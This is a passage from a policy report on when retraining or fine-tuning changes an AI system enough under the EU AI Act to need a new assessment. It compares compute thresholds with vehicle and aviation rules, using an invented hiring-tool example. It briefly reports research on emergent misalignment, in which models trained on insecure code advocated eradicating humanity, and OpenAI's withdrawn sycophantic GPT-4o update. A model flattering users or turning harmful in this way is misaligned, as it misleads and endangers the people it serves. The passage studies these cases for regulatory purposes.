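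Capability profiles are also limited because they measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. The paper acknowledges that a model's tendencies, and hence its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but it leaves a profile of tendencies to future work. It also identifies no method for setting reliable limits in advance on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change behaviour, and suggests that one is unlikely to appear soon. This is another reason for a retraining plan to require tests of each version before release.

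### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some of these answers advocated the eradication of humanity. Researchers call the effect "emergent misalignment".

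The share of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's group had picked because they produced interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that the group had fixed beforehand. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not occur when the researchers trained the models on secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as teaching material.

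If each example were 500 tokens long, fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier calculation on 6,000 examples would take about 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a millionth of the one-third threshold. The comparison with secure code is a stronger objection to using compute as a measure, because training on the same number of harmless examples of the same length takes just as many operations.

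Later studies found the effect less general than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, training each on both secure and insecure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. These two were among the largest models tested. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12, but that advice was much closer in subject to the test questions about harm and safety.

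Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the effect was often avoidable. In five of the seven affected runs on code, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before the broader misbehaviour appeared, so stopping earlier would have prevented it. For GPT-4o, lowering the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights, removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the intended skill. The learning rate does not affect the number of operations, so two fine-tunes with the same data and compute can produce quite different models.

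Other researchers have questioned how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. The paper also found that models' apparently rapid return to good behaviour after corrective training largely disappeared after controlling for response length. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares two fine-tuning methods on the same data and describes the effect as conditional on the method. These findings make emergent misalignment less alarming for the average company, but they do not support a compute threshold. If response length or training method matters that much, the number of operations is a poor guide to how a model's behaviour will change.

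Changing a single trait can take even less data. For experiments on flawed models, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used about 20 examples to make models with 7 to 20 billion weights sycophantic, or too eager to agree with users. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened even with small amounts of harmless data.

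### OpenAI's withdrawn update

A similar problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In a post on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

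The one-third threshold would not have applied to this update, however much compute it used, because OpenAI was changing its own model. A comparison of capability profiles would probably have missed the problem too, since the model was still as able to give honest answers as before. OpenAI made a mistake similar to Boeing's with the 737 MAX, assessing changes separately when they had to work together. The testers' unease was the best available warning, but it would not have counted under a rule that relied only on numerical results.

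### Fine-tunes that change little

Most fine-tuning does not have such dramatic effects. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets chosen because they can produce emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained each model on a control set with the same prompts but good answers. They compared every fine-tuned model with its original on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, using 3,202 test items. They left out items on the subject of the fine-tuning, to measure only its effects on other subjects.

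The models trained on good answers showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. This suggests that the legal publisher, which trains its model on ordinary court judgments, need not expect it to start deceiving people. The evidence is limited because the researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, and the eight measures would not detect other changes, such as the model becoming worse at summarising contracts.

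The experiment also shows that researchers can compare a model's tendencies before and after fine-tuning, a comparison the JRC study left for later. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour differed considerably in what they did wrong. A regulator that reduced the comparison to a single number might therefore treat a model that has become more deceptive like one that has become more abusive, although the two call for different safeguards.

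Better indicators than compute may eventually become available. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. A developer could use such a method to decide which behaviours to test most thoroughly. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which customers who fine-tune through an online interface usually do not have.

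### Is a crude threshold good enough?

The best argument for the one-third threshold is that a company can calculate whether it will cross it before training starts. Compute depends on the size of the model and the amount of data, and the company can plan both. A test of behaviour gives a result only after the company has paid for the training, and the result depends on choices that others may dispute. The same fine-tuned GPT-4o was misaligned in 20% or 6% of its answers, depending on the questions. Domingues and colleagues add that reported rates also vary with the model that grades the answers and the score that counts as misaligned. A company could therefore choose a test that kept it below the limit.

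A high threshold also spares thousands of small companies from duties they could hardly fulfil. Many of them only adapt a model's style or vocabulary, and the Commission wants to let them build on existing models without excessive burden.

The threshold is also almost unrelated to the risks of small fine-tunes. The insecure-code experiments would have to use about a million times as much compute to reach it. If the original provider does not learn of such a fine-tune and the modifier has no duties under Chapter V, perhaps no one is required to test the modified model. The gap is narrower if the model becomes part of a high-risk system, because the provider of that system must assess it.

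Numerical thresholds can also become outdated. The limit of 10²⁵ operations for presuming systemic risk dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and governments had urged it to. The one-third rule is less likely to become outdated because its threshold rises with the original model's compute, but the fallback for companies that do not know that compute depends on the fixed limits.

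How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the threshold is for. Most of the duties it triggers concern documentation and copyright, and a company that uses a third of the original compute will usually have added a lot of data worth documenting. A rough measure of scale is defensible for that purpose, but much less suitable for deciding whether a model needs a safety check. The Commission could keep the threshold for documentation and separately expect companies that distribute fine-tuned models to run a short, standard comparison of behaviour before and after fine-tuning. A common set of tests would leave companies less room to choose favourable ones, and would cost much less than a full evaluation.

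A compute threshold would give almost the reverse of a sensible result for the hiring software. If the provider refits the model from scratch each January on a similar amount of data, it uses about 100% of the original compute, even if the rankings hardly change. The supermarket that fine-tunes the same software on a few thousand of its own personnel records might use less than 1% of that compute yet make the software noticeably worse for older applicants.

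## Applying the vehicle and aircraft criteria to a retrained AI system

Vehicle and aviation law offer alternatives to a compute threshold, and they are easiest to judge when all are applied to one system. A suitable example from CERRE is a tool that a retailer buys from a vendor to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a profile of the required skills. The vendor has assessed the tool for that purpose, and CERRE describes several ways the vendor or the retailer might then change it.

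### Five changes to one hiring tool

Four of the five changes in the table come from CERRE. The fifth, fine-tuning for warehouse jobs, is adapted from a variant in which the retailer starts using the tool for all its vacancies.

No authority has applied vehicle or aviation rules to such a tool, so those two columns are inferences from the rules. The AI Act column is also an interpretation, although CERRE agrees that an unplanned extension to promotions is likely to be a substantial modification. Vehicle approval needs a list of features, and this report uses an invented one. In that list, the employment decision that the tool supports defines the type, the underlying model defines the variant, and the group of jobs and the shortlist cut-off define the version.

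| Change | Vehicle approval | Aviation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining on the last twelve months of applications | Same version; extension, because the old tests do not cover the new weights | Major at first, perhaps minor once the authority has accepted the method | New assessment if it affects compliance, unless the vendor planned and assessed it |
| Fine-tuning for warehouse jobs | New version; extension after new tests | Major; significant if the original assumptions about jobs or applicants no longer hold | Unclear whether the purpose changes; otherwise as for retraining |
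| Lower shortlist cut-off | New version; revision if the old tests cover the new cut-off, otherwise extension | Minor if the effect is not appreciable, otherwise major | No new assessment if the vendor assessed that range of cut-offs; otherwise it depends on the effect |
| Replacement of the underlying model | New variant; extension after extensive tests | Major; significant if the new model works on a different principle | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance, which is likely |
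| Extension to internal promotions | New type; new approval | Significant; substantial if most of the old evidence no longer applies | New assessment, unless the vendor planned and assessed it |

The three systems give the most similar results for the extension to promotions. In CERRE's original example, the retailer also gives the tool data from performance reviews and attendance records, and at the same time adds a feature that analyses applicants' video recordings. Under EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, the chapter on changes to type certificates, manufacturers should sort simultaneous changes into related and unrelated groups and judge each group separately. For example, a longer fuselage, a higher weight and more thrust belong together if all three serve to carry more passengers, but a modernised cockpit does not belong with them. By the same logic, the staff records belong with the extension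 to promotions, but the video feature is a separate change and would need its own evidence even if the vendor had planned for promotions from the start.

When one model replaces another, much depends on how different they are. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a study by academics and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes several methods of matching CVs to jobs. Some tools count weighted keywords, which is comparatively transparent. Others convert each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists, or use a language model for the whole task.

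Replacing a language model with its successor is like giving an aircraft a new engine of the same kind, which is normally not a significant change. Replacing a keyword counter with a language model is a bigger change, because the vendor can no longer trace a score to particular words and loses much of its evidence on transparency. The vendor may also struggle to find out how a new model differs from the old one. Punzi and colleagues point out that the vendor is responsible for the finished system but depends on the model's developer for technical information.

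### Retraining that raises accuracy and lowers women's chances

In CERRE's version of the scheduled retraining, the retailer's HR department retrains the tool, so the retailer would become the provider if the retraining were a substantial modification. For simplicity, suppose instead that the vendor retrains the tool. All the figures below are invented.

The vendor has kept 10,000 applications out of the training data, half from women and half from men. It runs both versions of the tool on them and measures accuracy as the share on which the tool's decision matches that of human recruiters.

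| | Assessed version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 84% |
| Women shortlisted | 1,500 of 5,000 (0.30) | 1,350 of 5,000 (0.27) |
| Men shortlisted | 1,650 of 5,000 (0.33) | 1,700 of 5,000 (0.34) |
| Women's rate divided by men's | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Accuracy and equality can move in opposite directions because the tool learns from recruiters' decisions. Suppose recruiters in the past year preferred applicants who could work late shifts, and fewer women than men offered to do so. The retrained tool has learned this preference, so it agrees with the recruiters more often and shortlists fewer women.

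The fall in the ratio is probably not due to chance. With 5,000 applicants of each sex, the 95% ranges are about 0.86 to 0.96 for the assessed version and 0.75 to 0.84 for the retrained one. With 500 of each, the ranges would be about 0.76 to 1.09 and 0.66 to 0.96, and the vendor might not be able to tell a real fall from random variation.

A list of features would not show this change, since the tool still ranks applicants for the same jobs with the same kind of model and the same cut-off. But an authority applying vehicle rules would also ask whether the old test results still cover the product, as a carmaker must under UN Regulation 156. They do not, so the vendor would have to repeat the tests, and the authority would compare the new results with the legal limits. The new version easily meets a minimum accuracy of 80%, and it would fail only if the law also set a minimum for the ratio.

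Under aviation rules, the retraining would be a major change if selection rates were among the characteristics that matter, because a fall from 0.91 to 0.79 would probably count as appreciable. Even if they were not, the change could be major because of the amount of new evidence it requires. A major change would require the vendor to show that the new version complies, but would not by itself require the vendor to withdraw it.

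The outcome under the AI Act depends on the vendor's plan. Without a plan, the retraining probably affects compliance and requires a new assessment. If the plan sets a minimum ratio of 0.85, it does not allow the vendor to release the new version. If the plan covers only accuracy, the vendor might claim that it foresaw the change and needs no new assessment. That claim seems weak, because a plan without a test for bias cannot show that future versions will meet the Act's requirements.

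Neither the AI Act nor CERRE gives a minimum for the ratio. Under American federal guidelines adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counted as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. The retrained tool's ratio is just below 0.80, but a tool with a ratio of 0.81 would be only slightly fairer.

### Features and behaviour

A product manager can consult a feature list before training begins, but the list can't usefully cover retraining, because if it included the weights, every retraining would create a new version.

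*Update Opacity* (2026) sorts changes to high-risk AI systems by type. Its data category includes new sources, relabelling and retraining to correct for drift, but also shifts in performance between subgroups. A vendor knows in advance that it will relabel its data, but has to measure whether performance has shifted. Lists of changes are therefore useful for deciding when to test, but testing is still needed to detect these shifts.

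*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a philosophical criterion based on behaviour instead. Under this criterion, an AI system remains the same over time only if it keeps its function, the requirements it has to meet and the degree to which it meets them. In Ferrario's example, a hospital uses a system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and changes how it explains its decisions. Its accuracy stays stable, but clinicians find that the explanations have become useless for talking to patients' families. By Ferrario's criterion, it is still the same system only if the provider determined the changes in advance and the system still performs as well as required.

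This is closer to what matters than a list of parts, but Ferrario combines the requirements into a single level of trustworthiness. In the hiring example, if accuracy counted four times as much as the selection ratio, the combined score would be 0.83 both before the retraining, (4 × 0.81 + 0.91) ÷ 5, and after it, (4 × 0.84 + 0.79) ÷ 5. Ferrario does not propose these weights, but with any average, a gain on one requirement can hide a loss on another. Setting a separate limit for each requirement avoids this problem.

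### Agreeing on what is appreciable

For aircraft noise, EASA treats an effect as "appreciable" if it exceeds numerical criteria set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Manufacturers and authorities can therefore do the same calculation and get the same answer.

There is not even agreement on what to calculate for hiring. Suppose the retailer lowers the retrained tool's shortlist cut-off, and the share of women shortlisted rises from 0.27 to 0.38 while the share of men rises from 0.34 to 0.46. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's rises from 0.79 to 0.83, but the gap between them grows from seven percentage points to eight. The retailer could honestly report either an improvement or a deterioration, depending on which measure it used.

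Aviation avoids most such disputes because its standards came before the tests. Alp explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study for Microsoft, that aircraft testing is closely linked to regulatory requirements, which define both the aircraft and the processes for creating them. The AI Act has requirements but hardly any published standards for measuring whether a system meets them.

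*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* suggests that, once a measure exists, a provider could declare the reliability of its training procedure by stating a minimum result and an upper bound on the probability of falling below it. For instance, the provider might declare that at most one retraining in twenty will produce a ratio below 0.85. Someone would still have to decide whether the ratio is the right measure and 0.85 the right minimum.

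### The assumptions behind the evidence

Aviation's criterion about certification assumptions is easier to apply to a retrained AI system. EASA's examples are pressurising a previously unpressurised cabin, operating a land-based aeroplane from water, and flying outside the approved limits. Most of the aircraft may work exactly as before, but the manufacturer collected its evidence for other conditions.

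The vendor of the hiring tool could write down its own assumptions under three headings:

- For training data, it might assume that recruiters' past decisions are a fair guide to who can do the job.
- For users, it might assume that recruiters look beyond the shortlist when few applicants are on it. In the process that Punzi and colleagues describe, HR staff always make the final decision.
- For conditions of use, it might assume that the retailer advertises entry-level shop jobs in one country and receives applications in one language.

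Before the yearly retraining, the vendor would check whether each assumption still holds. The recruiters' new preference for late shifts casts doubt on the assumption about training data, so the vendor has a reason to look for bias before it calculates any selection rates. The extension to promotions fails the same check, because nobody assumed that the tool would read attendance records. The method works only if the vendor also checks that its assumptions are true. Boeing explicitly assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS fault within seconds, but there was little evidence for this.

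The criterion also concerns the people who use the product. EASA tells manufacturers to assume that, in general, design changes can affect the approved data on matters such as crew training. A vendor could similarly assume that recruiters need new instructions after the tool is retrained, unless it has reason to think otherwise. For example, if the tool has become worse at judging applicants with foreign qualifications, recruiters should know to check those applications themselves.

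### Settings with a verified range

EASA's exception for parameters fits the shortlist cut-off well. Suppose applicants receive a score from 0 to 100, and the vendor has tested all 31 whole-number cut-offs from 50 to 80 on its 10,000 applications. If the retailer lowers the cut-off from 70 to 60, the vendor already knows the resulting accuracy and selection rates.

The retailer in CERRE's example can also adjust the weight the tool gives to qualities such as experience or language skills. Five such weights with 11 settings each give 11⁵ = 161,051 combinations. A computer could still test them all, or at least a large sample, and the vendor could block any that produced bad results.

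The aviation exception cannot cover retraining. Even a modest neural network might have ten million weights. If each could take only two values, the number of combinations would have about three million digits, which is far too many to test. Setting a permitted range for each weight would not help, because a weight's effect depends on the others. The vendor can specify the results that a retrained model must achieve, but then it has to test every new version, which the exception is meant to avoid.

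This bears on a legal question that *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes as open. Both assessment procedures in the AI Act assume that the provider tests a system at one point in time. If a system later drifts within known limits but along an unpredictable path, it is unclear whether the provider "foresaw" the change. By the logic of the parameter exception, which is an analogy and not EU case law, the provider foresaw the change only if it had shown that the system complies everywhere within those limits.

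### Which version to compare with

Small losses in the selection ratio can add up, as losses of accuracy can. If the ratio falls by 0.02 at each yearly retraining and the vendor tolerates a loss of 0.03, a vendor that compares each new version with the last assessed one will find at the second retraining that the total loss, 0.04, exceeds the limit.

Comparing a system with an assessed version has a weakness, because each new assessment sets a new baseline. This does little harm in aviation, where a manufacturer can reset the baseline only by meeting newer requirements. But a vendor that assesses itself could accept a ratio of 0.79 and measure the next decline from there. Preventing this also requires a fixed minimum, like the emission limits for cars.

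The test data also go out of date. Applications from 2028 may be a poor guide to the people who apply in 2034. The vendor therefore needs two test sets, an old one to measure how the software has changed and a recent one to measure how it treats current applicants.

If the vendor fine-tunes the tool separately for a dozen retailers, it has to decide which evidence belongs to which version. Ferrario argues that the AI Act itself has no criterion for deciding whether two AI systems in use at the same time count as the same. EASA approves a change only for the specific configurations the applicant considered. If the same limit applied to the hiring tool, good results for one retailer's version would not count as evidence for another's until the vendor had compared the two versions.

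### When an update disturbs other systems

Retraining one AI system may affect other products that nobody has changed. In CERRE's example of a hospital with four connected AI systems, a new version of the surgical risk score affects the anaesthesia and ward alarm systems, whose results help to allocate beds. CERRE expects that a planned update of the risk score, judged on its own, would not be a substantial modification.

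Suppose, again with invented figures, that the old version classed 200 of 1,000 patients as high-risk and the new one classes 150. The alarm system reacts to small changes in high-risk patients and only to larger ones in everyone else, so fifty patients now get a less sensitive alarm. That may be right if they really are at low risk, but the maker of the alarm system chose its settings for the old classifications and has not tested them with the new ones.

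Under EASA's rules for aircraft changes, an area counts as affected whenever it needs a new finding of compliance. For example, adding a fuel tank and a new fuel conditioning unit affects how the aircraft transfers fuel and measures its quantity, so EASA treats the existing tanks as affected even though they are physically the same. By that standard, the hospital's other three systems would all be affected, though CERRE does not make this comparison.

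The analogy does not extend to who has to act. An applicant for an aircraft change must identify everything the change affects on the aircraft. In the hospital, each company has assessed its own system, and nobody has assessed the combination. CERRE considers it unclear where the modification takes place here and who is responsible for it. It points to Article 72 of the AI Act, on monitoring after sale, and to Article 25(4), which requires suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will provide. Such an agreement could require the first company to supply old and new risk scores side by side for a few weeks. The hospital could then see which patients change class before the alarm system starts using the new scores.

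### Arguments for and against the analogy

Several papers recommend aviation rules as a template for regulating AI, mostly general-purpose models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that regulators could allow minor updates with little or no oversight and require a full re-evaluation after major ones. It also concludes that regulators have to evaluate a modification in context, as aviation authorities do when another company modifies an aircraft. Aviation law is less strict than this paper implies, because a major change normally requires new evidence only for the change and the areas it affects. *Certified Safe* (2024) bases its proposed approval system for the most advanced AI on the FAA and the FDA, including their monitoring of products after approval.

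Others doubt that approval can keep up with changes in AI systems. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024), which is about robots and other AI systems with a physical body, argues that a one-time approval misses later changes in performance and risk. It proposes "dynamic certification", in which evaluation continues during use and the certification changes with the system's behaviour. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on case studies from eight fields and concludes that no analogy fits AI perfectly. It also finds that strict testing before release offers strong assurance but can be expensive and slow to adapt. Microsoft has an interest in this finding because it would be subject to such rules, but the long delays in aviation rule-making are consistent with it.

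One objection is that a change to an aircraft usually has traceable effects, whereas retraining can alter anything a model does. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2023) says that an AI system's possible states are far harder to determine than even the most complex aircraft's. It does not settle whether the cause is the nature of AI or a lack of instruments and experience. The practical answer is to treat all of the model's behaviour as affected and repeat every test of it. This would be ruinously expensive for an aircraft, but a computer can score 10,000 applications overnight. Tests involving people take longer, but the vendor cannot skip them because, as Ferrario's hospital example shows, retraining may make explanations less useful even when accuracy is stable.

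Harm to people's rights is also harder to measure than airworthiness. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that the Act's combination of product safety and fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a related point about the Act's risk management rules, which accept a "residual risk" that the provider judges acceptable, a concept from product safety rather than rights. In the worked example, the retrained tool agrees with recruiters on 300 more applications and shortlists 150 fewer women. A woman who suffers unlawful discrimination has a claim however accurate the tool is on average, so the two numbers can't simply be weighed against each other, as a safety engineer might do.

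The aviation criteria can still be useful despite this objection if they decide only whether the system needs to be reassessed. The fall in the ratio is enough reason to reopen the assessment, even though a ratio of 0.79 does not prove discrimination. The retailer may be able to justify its preference for late shifts. Discrimination is also possible at a ratio of 0.95. The criteria are much less useful when the vendor lacks the data to apply them. It often does not know which applicants have a disability or belong to an ethnic minority, so it cannot calculate selection rates for those groups.

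Kaminski (2026) questions whether AI systems should be treated as products rather than as bureaucratic processes. In hiring, for example, the retailer chooses the cut-off and recruiters decide how far to trust the ranking, and either can change the outcome without changing the software. Writing down assumptions about users brings some of this into the assessment, but it gives the vendor no control over what the recruiters do.

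Frequent updates are a more practical problem. CERRE warns that a very broad reading of "substantial modification" would discourage companies from improving their systems. The article in Breaking Defense adds that companies can repair software much faster than a flawed physical prototype, and that software failures had so far rarely killed anyone. But repairing the hiring tool does not help the applicants it has already wrongly rejected. If the retailer received 10,000 applications a month, half of them from women, and discovered the problem after three months, about 450 fewer women would have reached the shortlist than under the old version. The vendor can update often and still avoid this by running the same comparison automatically before each release.

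The lack of an authority is harder to make up for. In aviation, companies need EASA's approval before they may classify changes themselves, and EASA has the final say on the most important classifications. The vendor of the hiring tool works under internal control and can use the same criteria without anyone checking its answers. If it decides that a fall from 0.91 to 0.79 is not appreciable, that decision stands until a market surveillance authority reviews it. Written criteria would at least let the authority check the decision, provided the vendor had to record the figures for both versions.
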